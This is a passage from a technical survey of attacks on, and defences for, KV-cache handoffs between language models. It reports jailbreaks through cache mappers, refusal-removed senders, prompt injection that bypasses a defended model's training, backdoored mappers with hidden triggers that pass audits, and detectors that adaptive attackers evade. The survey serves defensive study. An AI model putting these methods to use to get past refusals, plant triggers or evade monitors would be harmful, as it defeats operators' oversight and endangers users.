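These rows use different baselines and numbers of requests, so they can't be used to rank the attackers. For example, the baseline in the second row is the receiver reading the same jailbreak itself, while the baseline in the last row is an attack optimised against the receiver alone.

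The simplest attack requires no knowledge of the system. Baser and colleagues put 159 requests into each of ten published prompt templates known to get past some models' refusals. Of the 240 comparisons across all settings, 93 showed a significant rise over the native run, and 79 remained significant after a correction for testing ten templates. A receiver that resists a known jailbreak in its own safety tests may therefore fail against it after a handoff.

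In the switching attack, the system converts the cache back and forth between the two models before either answers. Coding assistants already let users change models with a command. Through one Qwen mapper, compliance rose from 20.0–22.5% to 36–39% over two to five switches, while MMLU stayed at 66–74%. The models wrote no text between switches in this test. In a real conversation they would, and the tokens that the receiver processed itself might restore some of its usual refusals. But a longer converted history might outweigh those tokens, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work in practice.

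Controlling the sender gave the most consistent results. Baser and colleagues replaced the sender with a public version of the same model modified not to refuse, then sent plain harmful requests. Compliance rose by 16.3 to 45.4 points across all 24 settings. On StrongREJECT, a separate set of 313 harmful requests, it rose by 16.0 to 64.9 points. The altered sender raised compliance by 16 to 48 points more than the original sender did through the same mapper, so conversion errors can't explain the increase.

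A model without refusals will answer harmful requests by itself, so the attacker's potential gain from the handoff is the larger model's competence. Baser and colleagues counted which requests the receiver answered, though they did not set out to measure the attacker's gain over the altered sender. One altered Qwen sender answered 187 requests that the receiver refused on its own, and the receiver answered 123 of them after the handoff. With a second altered sender, the receiver answered 69 of 145 such requests.

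An operator may have more to fear from unknowingly installing a tampered sender, which weakens refusals for all its users even though it tested the receiver. A capability check might not reveal the mistake, because the Qwen receiver still scored 69.4% on MMLU and 76.8% on GSM8K with an altered sender.

When the handoff was reversed, so that a larger altered model sent its cache to a smaller receiver, compliance still rose in all 24 settings, by 20.8 to 59.2 points. Baser and colleagues tested six SwaT mappers between models from different families, with an altered sender. Compliance on StrongREJECT rose with all six mappers, by 12.1 to 77.3 points, but compliance on HarmBench did not change with two of them.

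The white-box attack achieved the highest success rate against a receiver in the main jailbreak tests. It succeeded on 37 of 40 requests (92.5%) through a handoff, compared with 15 of 40 (37.5%) for an attack optimised against the receiver alone. Baser and colleagues chose requests that both paths refused without an attack, so every success was due to the attack.

That result comes from one Llama setting, the SwaT mapper fitted on conversations. The attack reached 90.0% through the corresponding mappers on Qwen and Ministral. Other mappers gave the attacker little or no advantage. Through the Qwen ridge mapper fitted on web text, the attack reached 62.5%, compared with 65.0% against the receiver alone. The handoff gave a significant advantage in 11 of the 24 settings, so how much it helps a white-box attacker depends heavily on the mapper.

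### When another model reads the web page

Unlike a jailbreak, where the user wants the harmful answer, indirect prompt injection involves an innocent user and a third party who plants an instruction in a document that the system will read. *CacheBridge* lists retrieved passages and tool results among the material that systems carry over when they switch models, so this risk isn't limited to systems that delegate research.

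In the coding assistant that Baser and colleagues describe, a cheaper model reads a web page and the main model writes a patch from the converted cache. The developer has trained the main model to ignore instructions in untrusted files, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the page. Only the cheaper model encodes that instruction, so the main model's defence cannot act on it.

The tests of this arrangement used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its chat format has a separate role for untrusted data, and the model was trained to ignore instructions there. The sender was an undefended 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The tests covered the handoff back to the main model, but they used benchmark texts rather than a real coding assistant or live web page.

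The first benchmark consisted of 208 tasks from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. The data for each task contained a planted instruction to print a harmless word. Baser and colleagues tried eight published variants of the attack and counted an attempt as successful if the reply began with that word. The second benchmark consisted of 3,000 items from TaskTracker, in which the planted instructions are harmful questions, jailbreak attempts or requests for code.

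| Model that encodes the text | Model that answers | AlpacaFarm injections followed | TaskTracker injections followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended 8B | Defended 8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Undefended 8B | Undefended 8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Undefended 8B, no mapper | Defended 8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| 3B, ridge mapper fitted on web text | Defended 8B | 29.7% | 12.4% |
| 3B, SwaT fitted on conversations | Defended 8B | 44.2% | 17.6% |
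| 3B, nonlinear mapper fitted on conversations | Defended 8B | 1.9% | 20.1% |

The most informative test used no mapper. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a fine-tuned version of the undefended 8B model, so it can read that model's cache directly. When it did, it kept roughly its usual capability but followed 31.9% of the AlpacaFarm injections, compared with 0.4% when it encoded the text itself. The undefended model follows 34.7%, so the reduction from the defence shrank from 34.3 points to 2.8. On TaskTracker, it shrank from 22.7 points to 5.1. Most of the protection therefore comes from how the defended model encodes the data, and a perfectly accurate mapper wouldn't preserve it.

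The highest figure, 44.2%, came from the SwaT mapper, one of eight tested. The four mappers fitted on web text gave 26.2 to 29.7%. The SwaT mapper also raised the undefended model's rate from 34.7 to 54.0%, so the handoff made injections more effective as well as bypassing the defence. Through the four web-text mappers, the defended model still followed injections 12 to 18 percentage points less often than the undefended one, so some of the defence evidently survived, though much less than in the native run.

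One benchmark isn't enough to judge how well a mapper resists injection. The nonlinear mapper fitted on conversations had an attack success rate of 1.9% on AlpacaFarm, but this figure overstates its protection because the receiver refused the whole request on 46 to 69% of the prompts in one group of attacks. On TaskTracker, the same mapper had the highest attack success rate of all eight.

Baser and colleagues compare the latent handoff with a main model that reads the page itself. They don't compare it with a handoff in which the cheaper model writes a text summary, so their experiments don't measure how much risk a latent handoff adds for an assistant that already delegates in text. An injection could also compromise the summary, since the 3B model followed 42.7% of the AlpacaFarm injections when it answered alone. But the main model would encode the summary itself, so its defence might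 still work.

Fitting a mapper specifically for Meta-SecAlign-8B might preserve more of the defence. Baser and colleagues used mappers fitted for the undefended version, with no examples of the separate data role. The main model could also encode the user's instruction itself and receive only the page as a converted cache, but no published mapper supports this. The test without a mapper gives little reason to expect either change to restore the defence fully. The most direct way to keep the defence is to give the defended model the original page as text and accept the extra computation for prefill.

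### Mappers that respond to a hidden trigger

A mapper's supplier can add a backdoor to it that weakens refusals only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger, for example by adding poisoned examples to the calibration data. The attacker doesn't need to change either language model.

The ridge formula explains how poisoned data can work even if the attacker doesn't know the operator's own data. The fit depends on the calibration examples only through the sums XᵀX and XᵀY, and each extra example adds to both. The attacker's examples can teach the mapper to associate the trigger with the internal states of a receiver that doesn't refuse. Other examples teach it to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

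With the web-text ridge mapper for Qwen, the trigger raised compliance with harmful requests to between 38.3% and 49.2%, depending on the weight of the poisoned data. With a clean mapper, the same trigger gave a rate of 20.8%. MMLU and GSM8K scores did not fall, and the statistical measure of fit dropped by only 0.02 to 0.03.

Without the trigger, the poisoned mapper appeared safer than the clean one. The receiver complied with 13.3 to 13.8% of harmful requests through the poisoned mapper and 22.1% through the clean one. This is probably because the poisoned data included harmful requests without the trigger, matched to the receiver's own normal states. Those examples taught the poisoned mapper to preserve refusals better than ordinary web text taught the clean one. An auditor who compared the two mappers on standard harmful prompts would therefore choose the one with the backdoor.

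The attack worked on ridge and nonlinear mappers in all three families. With the trigger, compliance was 46.7 to 77.1% through poisoned mappers, compared with 10.0 to 38.3% through clean ones. For five of the six SwaT mappers, it was 72.9 to 96.2% when poisoned, compared with 28.8 to 46.2% when clean. CacheBridge was the most resistant because each of its regressions uses few input features, which makes it hard to fit the poisoned examples without disturbing the rest of the fit. In three of the six CacheBridge settings, the poisoned mapper lost at least 24 points on GSM8K, which an ordinary capability test would reveal.

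Trying a few suspicious words can't rule out a trigger that only the attacker knows. For ridge mappers, it is better to fit the mapper in-house from trusted text and verified copies of both models. Heo and colleagues report a time of 47 to 87 minutes per model pair, which suggests that this is practical, at least for a team with comparable hardware.

### Repeated handoffs wear down the receiver

Each conversion introduces errors, and the next mapper in a chain converts those errors along with the content. Whoever routes the caches can therefore damage the receiver by sending a message back and forth, without editing any numbers directly. A careless routing policy could cause the same damage.

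Baser and colleagues passed ordinary requests through up to six handoffs in each of the 24 settings. From the third handoff onwards, GSM8K accuracy was significantly below that of the native run in every chain. After six handoffs, accuracy had fallen by 28.0 to 92.4 points, and 16 of the 24 chains solved at most 10% of the problems.

Some tests miss this damage. After three handoffs through either of the Qwen CacheBridge mappers, GSM8K accuracy fell from about 91% to 8.0%, while MMLU accuracy was still 71.2%. GSM8K requires a chain of reasoning in which an early mistake can spoil the answer, whereas MMLU scores a single token. Monitoring refusals wouldn't reveal it either, because the receiver kept answering.

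An operator can limit the damage by counting how many times a cache has been converted and setting a maximum. Once a cache reaches that limit, the receiver should recompute it from the original text. This requires a full prefill and is possible only if the system has kept the text.

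## Proving where a message came from

An operator can stop an on-path attacker by having the receiver reject any message that lacks proof that an honest sender produced it for this session. Standard cryptography can provide that proof. Compromised senders are a harder problem because they can sign harmful messages.

### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, recomputes the tag from the message that arrived and compares it with the tag the sender attached. If anyone has changed even one bit of the message, the tags won't match, and an attacker without the key can't work out the right tag for the altered message.

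HMAC, a widely used type of MAC, builds the tag from a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short digest. A plain digest isn't enough, because an attacker who changes the message can simply compute a new one. HMAC therefore mixes in the key K twice:

tag = H((K ⊕ opad) ∥ H((K ⊕ ipad) ∥ m)).

Here m is the message, H is the hash function, ∥ joins two pieces of data, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. The outer hash prevents an attacker from extending a message. SHA-256, the usual choice for H, processes its input block by block, so with a single hash, someone who knew H(K ∥ m) could continue the calculation and get a valid digest for a longer message without knowing K.

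Unlike a digital signature, a MAC can't prove to a third party who created a message, because the sender and receiver share the key and either could have produced the tag. If several senders share one key, any of them can impersonate the others, so each sender needs its own key.

### What the tag has to cover

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero apply HMAC-SHA256 to the messages that specialists send to a coordinator. The tag covers a manifest, a short record that describes the cache and includes its digest.

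| Field in the manifest | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Specialist's identity | Presenting one specialist's cache as another's |
| Question and session | Replaying a cache from an earlier question |
| Model | Substituting a cache from another model with the same dimensions |
| Hash of the visible text | Pairing an honest statement with a different cache |
| Tensor metadata, such as shape | Making the receiver read the same bytes as a different tensor |
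| SHA-256 digest of the cache | Changing any number in the cache |

Before loading the cache, the receiver must recompute the digest from the bytes it received. If it relied on the digest in the manifest, it would be checking only the manifest. The published fields don't include a message counter, so a system whose agents send several messages per session should add one. Otherwise an attacker could replay an earlier message from the same session.

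A model's name may not identify it precisely enough. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examines servers that share a store of caches but run different adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model), weight versions, numerical precisions or cache formats. If the store's lookup key omits one of these, a request can retrieve a cache from the wrong configuration, which can change the output or lower accuracy even with no attacker involved. The manifest should therefore identify the exact weights and format.

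VeilKV, an authenticated encryption scheme by Yi and colleagues, ties each protected cache to a model, an owner and a request. In their tests, VeilKV rejected caches when they changed any of these fields, altered encrypted bytes or cut the cache short.

A tag matches only the exact bytes it was computed from, so a cache needs a new tag after any legitimate change. For example, a mapper that converts the cache should check the sender's tag before tagging its own output. The receiver then has to trust the mapper as well as the sender.

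Brito and Baquero ran records from their earlier experiments through the check. It accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 tampered ones. But the earlier runs had saved only metadata, not the full tensors, so this mainly tests whether the software handles the records correctly. In smaller tests on actual cache contents, the check accepted an original piece of cache, then rejected it after a change to a single value, multiplication by 8, a sign reversal, or use of the wrong session or key.

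### What to do with a message that fails

If a message fails the check, the coordinator can drop it and answer from the other specialists' caches, or use that specialist's visible text in place of its cache. Brito and Baquero compared these policies by treating one specialist's message per question as having failed. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Coordinator's response | HiddenBench (65 questions) | HotPotQA (100 questions) |
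|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.323 | 0.470 |
| Uses a message altered by the white-box attack | 0.077 | 0.160 |
| Drops the message | 0.338 | 0.450 |
| Uses the visible text instead | 0.185 | 0.460 |

Dropping the message restored nearly all the lost accuracy on both benchmarks. On HiddenBench, it also gave ten more correct answers than falling back to text. On HotPotQA, the two policies differed by one question, which is too little to favour either. The HiddenBench system that mixed caches with fallback text got three fewer questions right than the system that used text throughout (0.231). The coordinator may handle the mixture poorly, but the difference is small.

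Falling back to text also requires a separate tag for the text. When the tag on the whole message fails, the receiver can't tell which part the attacker changed, so it has no reason to trust the visible text either.

Dropping messages also gives the attacker a way to suppress evidence. In a separate test without an attack, Brito and Baquero removed specialists from the system and found that 10 of its 21 correct answers depended on one particular specialist. An attacker who knew which specialist mattered could corrupt its message so that the coordinator would discard it, a risk that the average scores above do not show.

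In a chain such as LatentMAS, dropping a handoff could remove everything the earlier models contributed, so the receiver needs to request the message again or recompute it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) recomputes stored cache blocks that fail a check. Its system hashes each block when it enters the store and checks the hash at every reuse. If the hash doesn't match, the system removes the block and runs a fresh prefill. The hash has no key, so this catches accidental corruption but not an attacker who can replace both the block and its stored hash.

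### KVMark: a pattern inside the cache

In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) put a watermark in the cache itself to prove where a message came from. They tested it on LatentMAS with four Qwen3-4B agents. The operator holds a master secret and derives a separate key for each agent by hashing the secret with the agent's role, such as "critic".

For each layer, the key selects 16 of the 128 dimensions in every attention head. It also generates a random-looking sign σ, either +1 or −1, for each position, head and selected dimension. The sender changes each selected number v to

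ṽ = v + ασ,

where α sets the strength of the mark. It does the same to the keys, with different dimensions and signs.

To find the mark, the verifier regenerates the signs and multiplies the received values ṽ by them. Since σ² = 1, this gives σṽ = σv + α. The natural values v are unrelated to the signs, so the average of σv over many numbers tends towards zero, while α remains. The verifier averages over the heads and measures the cosine similarity between the result and a constant vector. It then averages these scores over all layers and over keys and values, and accepts the message if the final score is above 0.01. Honest messages in the full chain scored 0.307 on average and never below 0.291. With the wrong key, the same caches scored at most 0.007.

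The varying signs also hide the mark. A constant offset would shift the average of the 16 chosen dimensions, and an attacker who found them could try to copy the mark onto a forged cache. Beheshti and Xu tried nine statistical ways of finding the dimensions without the key. The best found 3 of the 16 on average, compared with 2 by guessing.

Beheshti and Xu also trained two types of classifier to tell marked caches from unmarked ones. These were right at most 37% and 23% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Beheshti and Xu take this as evidence that the mark is undetectable, but errors this consistent suggest a problem with the test, perhaps that marked and unmarked copies of the same cache were split between the training and test data.

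KVMark varies the strength of its mark, α, by layer because the values in Qwen3-4B grow by a factor of up to 144 with depth. An α of 0.03 is about as large as the typical value in the first layer, where it would be conspicuous, but tiny compared with values near the last layer. KVMark uses 0.003 for values in the first five layers, 0.03 in the next 19 and 0.15 in the last 12. Keys are larger, so it uses 0.30 for them in every layer. The same settings worked on Qwen3-8B, but Beheshti and Xu expect other model families to need recalibration.

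A mark that depends only on the agent's role would still be valid if an attacker replayed an old cache. To prevent this, KVMark can mix a hash of the current question into the key, which reduced the number of replayed caches that passed from all 500 to one.

The mark had no clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy changed from 92.0% to 92.4% on GSM8K, from 92.2% to 93.4% on ARC-Challenge (school science), from 67.2% to 67.7% on MBPP+ (programming) and from 71.0% to 69.0% on MedQA (medicine). The samples, of 300 to 500 questions, were too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

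Speed is a more obvious problem. For a cache of only 14 tokens, adding the mark took about 224 milliseconds and checking it took about 154. Beheshti and Xu say both times grow linearly with length, which would mean roughly 27 seconds in total for 1,000 tokens. Most of that time is spent generating the signs in Python, and they expect a GPU implementation to be much faster.

### Tampered caches still pass

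Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under every tampering attack, but "detection" here means that the verifier still found the mark. Under their rule, the verifier accepts a message when it finds the mark, so the receiver would have used every tampered message.

| Change to the cache | Average score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compression to 8-bit integers | 0.296 | 93.0% |
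| Average-difference steering, strength 1 | 0.306 | 86.8% |
| Average-difference steering, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Average-difference steering, strength 4 | 0.287 | 1.0% |
| Random noise in values only, strength 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Random noise in keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |

The formula explains why. If an attacker adds δ to a marked value, the verifier's multiplication gives σv + α + σδ. The attacker's change is unrelated to the signs, so σδ also averages towards zero and α remains. The change lowers the score only by making the numbers larger overall, which reduces the cosine similarity. Beheshti and Xu call the mark fragile, meaning that any harmful change would disrupt it, but their results contradict this.

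A higher threshold would help with crude attacks. At 0.29, the verifier would reject the heavy noise and still accept all the honest messages in the experiment. But it would usually miss steering at strength 2, which scored higher than harmless compression. In a system that never compresses its caches, a separate threshold for each handoff might work better, though Beheshti and Xu did not test this. The three handoffs averaged 0.314, 0.311 and 0.294, and these differences account for nearly all the variation in honest scores.

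The noise result is also relevant to whether values need protection. Wang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy when they steered values alone, but in the noise experiment, random noise in the values reduced accuracy to zero.

KVMark's ability to show which layers an attacker changed is similarly limited. Beheshti and Xu added noise to the values in layers 19 to 35, then compared clean and attacked copies of the same caches across 500 samples. The scores of all 17 attacked layers dropped significantly, with no false alarms in the other 19. But a receiver doesn't have the clean copy, and if it did, it could compare the numbers directly. False alarms were also impossible in this test, because the untouched layers were identical in both copies. Beheshti and Xu suggest that in practice a defender could compare each layer's score with a typical one, but the drops were small. At layer 19,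 for example, the average fell from 0.136 to 0.122.

KVMark is therefore better for showing that a cache came from a particular agent than for showing that nobody has altered it. Its one advantage over a MAC is that the mark survives 8-bit compression, which would invalidate a MAC's tag. The mark doesn't survive compression that removes tokens, because the signs depend on position.

### Can KVMark catch a compromised sender?

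The main gap in Brito and Baquero's scheme is that a compromised specialist can sign its own harmful cache. KVMark, by Beheshti and Xu, doesn't fully close this gap, because each agent has its own key and a compromised agent can mark anything it likes. Beheshti and Xu present KVMark as a solution, arguing that such a sender can't produce a valid mark without the secret key, but in their threat model they acknowledge the problem and call the case only partly addressed.

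The partial solution relies on the way caches accumulate along the LatentMAS chain, so the planner's mark should still be present when the message reaches the last agent. If the critic discards the planner's work and sends something else, that mark disappears. In normal runs, the verifier found the planner's mark at the end of the chain 500 times out of 500. When the critic ignored its input, the verifier found the mark only 3 times. When the critic marked its replacement with its own key, the verifier found the critic's mark every time, which identified the agent responsible.

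This catches an agent that throws away earlier work, but Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that it misses one that keeps the earlier cache and appends harmful content. The tampering results suggest that a compromised critic could also get around it by adding a steering vector to the planner's part of the cache while leaving the planner's mark detectable.

MACs could do the same job more strictly. If each agent tags its own part of the cache with its own key, a verifier at the end of the chain can confirm that every earlier part is present and unaltered. The critic can't produce a valid tag for a changed version of the planner's part, though it can still append any content under its own key.

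### What the counts prove

Results such as "1,500 out of 1,500" are easy to overinterpret. If a check fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the largest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the result. For 1,500 trials, that is 0.2%.

KVMark's 1,500 handoffs came from 500 runs of three handoffs each, and handoffs from the same run are not fully independent. Counting only the runs would give a bound of 0.6%. The trials measured how often the verifier recognised honest messages, so the bound applies to the rate of false alarms, not the rate at which tampered messages get through.

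None of the 1,500 wrong-key checks on full-length caches passed, which suggests that fewer than about 0.2% of wrong keys would pass under those conditions. In another test with shorter caches, 2 of 500 wrong keys (0.4%) passed, because short caches give noisier scores. Raising the threshold would fix this problem, since genuine messages score far higher.

To forge a MAC tag without the key, an attacker must guess a 256-bit number or find a weakness in HMAC or SHA-256, which cryptographers have studied for decades. This holds for every possible change to the cache, so the MAC's security doesn't depend on the number of changes tested. Brito and Baquero's 295 rejections alone would, by the same arithmetic, allow a miss rate of up to 1%, which is worse than KVMark's figure. Their trials are useful for finding mistakes in the software, such as a field that the manifest omits.

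### Recomputing the message

A tag can't show that the sender computed its cache honestly. If the sender also supplies the text behind the cache, a verifier with the same weights can recompute the cache from that text and compare the two. This could expose a sender that overwrote its cache or used a different model.

The two results will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the GPU model, its software and how many requests it is processing at once. Small differences build up over many layers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to the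 same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

The results of two separate computations normally have to be compared within a tolerance. Comparing their hashes is unsuitable, because a single different bit produces an unrelated digest. Hashes can still show that bytes arrived unchanged.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) sets such a tolerance for services that run open models for customers. Once every 32 tokens, the service records the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's hidden state, because rounding affects large numbers least. The verifier processes the prompt and answer together in one prefill, which is much faster than generating the answer. It then counts how many of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's order of magnitude.

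Honest runs differed in up to 16 of the 128 numbers even when both used a single A100 GPU, and in up to 28 across all the hardware and software combinations. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 differences. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt changed at least 67 numbers, and using a different model changed at least 125, so the method distinguished honest runs from altered ones in every case they tested.

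Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive version. Both sides multiply the hidden state by the same random matrix, which reduces it to a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the results. This let them tell from two tokens whether a service had compressed its weights to 4 bits. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different hardware. For one Qwen3 model, detecting an 8-bit KV cache with near-perfect accuracy took 0.375 bytes of data per token with the same type of GPU on both sides, and 30 bytes with different types.

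### Applying recomputation to latent messages

These methods need changes before they can protect a latent channel. They record hidden states, which are not part of a KV cache, so a compromised sender could submit an honest record along with a tampered cache. The verifier must compare the keys and values that the receiver will use. It must also check reasoning that the sender never wrote as text. In LatentMAS, the verifier could repeat the reasoning steps, but it would have to run them one at a time, and rounding errors could accumulate.

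The computation needed to check a message is another obstacle. If the receiver uses the same model as the sender, checking a whole message means repeating the prefill that the handoff was supposed to save, and the receiver could then use its own result instead. With a mapper, the verifier only has to rerun the smaller sending model, so some of the saving remains.

Operators can also check a random sample of messages. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, used TOPLOC this way. Contributors couldn't know which results it would check, and it rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work. This works well against someone who cheats repeatedly to save money. If a verifier checks 5% of messages and always recognises tampering, it has a 95% chance of catching an attacker who alters 60 messages, but only a 5% chance of catching one who alters a single message.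 Random checks are therefore not enough for a channel where one bad message could do serious harm.

The tolerance can let some tampering go undetected. Ong and colleagues say that small changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and they did not test compressed KV caches. An attacker could also design a change to fit within the tolerance. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tests verification against such tampering, which alters the answer while keeping the largest last-layer numbers nearly unchanged. A latent channel would need the same test with optimised changes to the cache.

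A system can avoid the need for a tolerance by making its computation deterministic. Karvonen and colleagues note that special GPU routines can remove much of the variation when the model, software and device stay the same, and the verifier can then require an exact match. *Vosti* (2026) extends this to cache reuse in a fixed deployment and reports that several production systems now offer related modes. *Vosti* also limits reuse to identical preceding text, which is the safeguard against HijackKV. An operator who controls both ends of a latent channel may be able to use this approach, but it won't work when the sender and verifier run different hardware.

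Cryptographic proofs of computation let a verifier check the work without rerunning the model, but they are still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports about 13.9 hours per inference for its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and 46 seconds to verify the proof. The verifier doesn't need the model's weights, so a sender could keep the model private. To save time, the method divides the computation into 163 chunks and proves only five. If the five are chosen at random, a sender who tampers with one chunk has about a 97% chance of avoiding the check.

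Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching internal state shows only that the model could have produced it from the given text, not that the model wrote the text. Even a perfect recomputation check would therefore accept messages from a specialist that lies in words, or from an honest sender that read a web page with a planted instruction.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a receiver trust the sending machine without repeating its work. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The hardware hashes the software loaded into the TEE, then signs the hash with a key that the receiver can trace to the manufacturer. If the hash matches that of an approved version, the receiver can accept a message key created inside the TEE. An attacker who took over the rest of the machine would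 still lack the message key and be unable to change the software in the TEE.

For a latent channel, the measurement should include the weights of the sending model and any mapper. This could stop a hosting company from quietly replacing the sender with a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It wouldn't help an operator who had approved a tampered model, because the hardware would correctly report that the approved model was running. Brito and Baquero did not test attestation, so their results don't show how well it would work.

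Attestation is also harder when the protected area doesn't include the GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) has a TEE send attention calculations to an untrusted GPU and check the answers. Rounding is a problem here too, so the system accepts errors up to twice the largest seen in clean runs. Its outputs stayed very close to those of ordinary inference, but a compromised GPU could still make changes within that limit.

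Shortcuts that make such checks faster can weaken them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on Soter, a system that hides test calculations among the real ones it sends to an untrusted processor. Soter builds its tests from a fixed set of secret values, so the tests all lie in a small subspace. An attacker who learns to recognise the tests can answer them correctly and tamper with the other calculations. KV-Cloak had a similar weakness because it also reused its secrets across requests. The attack on Soter didn't need to break the TEE, and the paper doesn't cover hardware side channels, such as timing or power use, that might leak secrets from inside it.

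## Inspecting a message before it is used

A message from a compromised sender can carry a valid signature, so the receiver has to judge it by its content. The receiver can read any text that arrives with the cache, measure the numbers in the cache, or have a language model describe what the numbers represent. Researchers have tested the first two checks against attackers. They developed the third to understand what a single model is doing, and have tested it mainly on hidden states that nobody had tampered with.

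### Reading the text that comes with the cache

In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist sends the coordinator a short written statement along with its cache. An optional verifier scores the statement. If the verifier rejects it, the coordinator uses neither the statement nor the cache.

When one specialist per question told fluent lies, the verifier rejected 33 of the 65 liars (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest specialists (47%), a gap small enough to be chance. Of the specialists it rejected, 27% were lying, compared with the 26% expected from picking specialists at random. The coordinator answered 13 of the 65 questions correctly with the filter and 15 without it. One likely reason for the false alarms is that honest specialists on this benchmark hold different facts, so a true statement can look out of place beside the others.

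The verifier has even less evidence to use when the attacker alters the cache but leaves a plausible statement. With the filter, the coordinator got 10 questions right after random replacement of the cache and 9 after multiplication by 8. Without the filter, it got none right under either attack, compared with 21 when there was no attack. The partial recovery could be due to luck, since a filter that discards about half of all specialists will sometimes discard the bad one.

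When nobody was attacking, the filter also reduced the number of correct answers from 22 to 20 and raised the estimated response time from 2.4 to 4.5 seconds. The version of the system that exchanges only text took 3.0 seconds, so the filter cancels the latent channel's speed advantage.

A better verifier might catch more false statements, but checking a statement still wouldn't verify the cache sent with it. Brito and Baquero limited generated text to 32 tokens. A token from Qwen3's vocabulary carries at most about 17.2 bits, so a statement holds at most about 550 bits. The caches averaged 279 MB per question, or roughly 72 MB per specialist, which is about a million times the size of a statement. An attacker who can write tensors can choose every number in the cache and send the same statement with any of the resulting caches.

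The sender computes a 256-bit digest from the cache itself, but no such calculation connects an English sentence to a cache. The digest is shorter than the statement, so length alone isn't the problem.

### Measuring the numbers in the cache

Crude tampering often leaves abnormally large values in a cache. A receiver can check for these without the secret key it would need to check for the watermark that Beheshti and Xu put in their caches.

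Brito and Baquero's simplest check compares the size of a specialist's keys for the reasoning steps it didn't write out with the median for the other specialists. If the ratio exceeds 1.25, the coordinator discards that specialist's message, but it discards at most one message per question. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, and scores are the share of exactly correct answers.

| Change to one specialist's cache | Altered messages rejected | Score without attack | Score under attack | Score with the check |
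|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, HiddenBench | 65 of 65 | 0.323 | 0.000 | 0.338 |
| Multiplication by 8, HiddenBench | 65 of 65 | 0.323 | 0.000 | 0.385 |
| Random replacement, HotPotQA | 7,405 of 7,405 | 0.448 | 0.000 | 0.433 |
| Multiplication by 8, HotPotQA | 7,405 of 7,405 | 0.448 | 0.000 | 0.439 |
| White-box change of normal size, HiddenBench | 0 of 65 | 0.323 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| White-box change of normal size, HotPotQA | 0 of 100 | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

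The check rejected none of the 253 honest messages on HiddenBench, and it caught all the crude corruptions on the larger Qwen3-8B too. But Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after the attacks, and they let the check reject at most one message, which matched the number of attackers. With two corrupted specialists, that limit let many altered messages through, and raising it to two removed about half of the evidence.

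A size check restricts an attacker who has no gradients. The random replacements and borrowed entries of normal size passed the check but did no measurable harm. The check offers little protection when the attacker can compute gradients through the coordinator.

More elaborate detectors helped only a little. The best simple statistic caught 35% of altered messages at a threshold that rejected 5% of unaltered ones. Brito and Baquero then trained a detector to pick out the most suspicious message for each question. The detector raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 11 out of 65 under a white-box attack that was not designed to evade it.

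When the attacker also optimised against the detector, the detector rejected none of the 65 malicious specialists, so any message it discarded was honest. This matters more than the coordinator's score. The coordinator got 6 questions right with the detector and 7 when specialists were discarded at random at the same rate, which is too small a difference to show that the detector was worse than random choice. In an earlier test on 12 questions, a similar detector ranked the malicious specialist as the most suspicious in 8 cases, but in only 1 after the attacker adapted.

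Wang and colleagues report better results on LatentMAS, against attackers who did not try to avoid detection. Their detector learns the typical size of the internal states at each layer from clean runs, then flags runs that depart too far from these sizes. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured 4 to 5% on new clean runs. The table shows the share of attacks on GSM8K that the detector flagged. The attacks on handoffs changed both keys and values.

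| What the attacker changes | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff, PCA direction | 85% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Handoff, learned direction | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden states inside a model, PCA direction | 5% | 5% | 12% | 48% |
| Hidden states inside a model, learned direction | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The detector became reliable against PCA attacks on handoffs before those attacks became harmful. In the planner's handoff, the attacks did little harm below strength 4, and at that strength the detector caught all PCA attacks on handoffs. However, it flagged changes made to hidden states with learned vectors no more often than clean runs, even though those changes did severe damage. A compromised sender could make such changes inside its own model before it produces a message.

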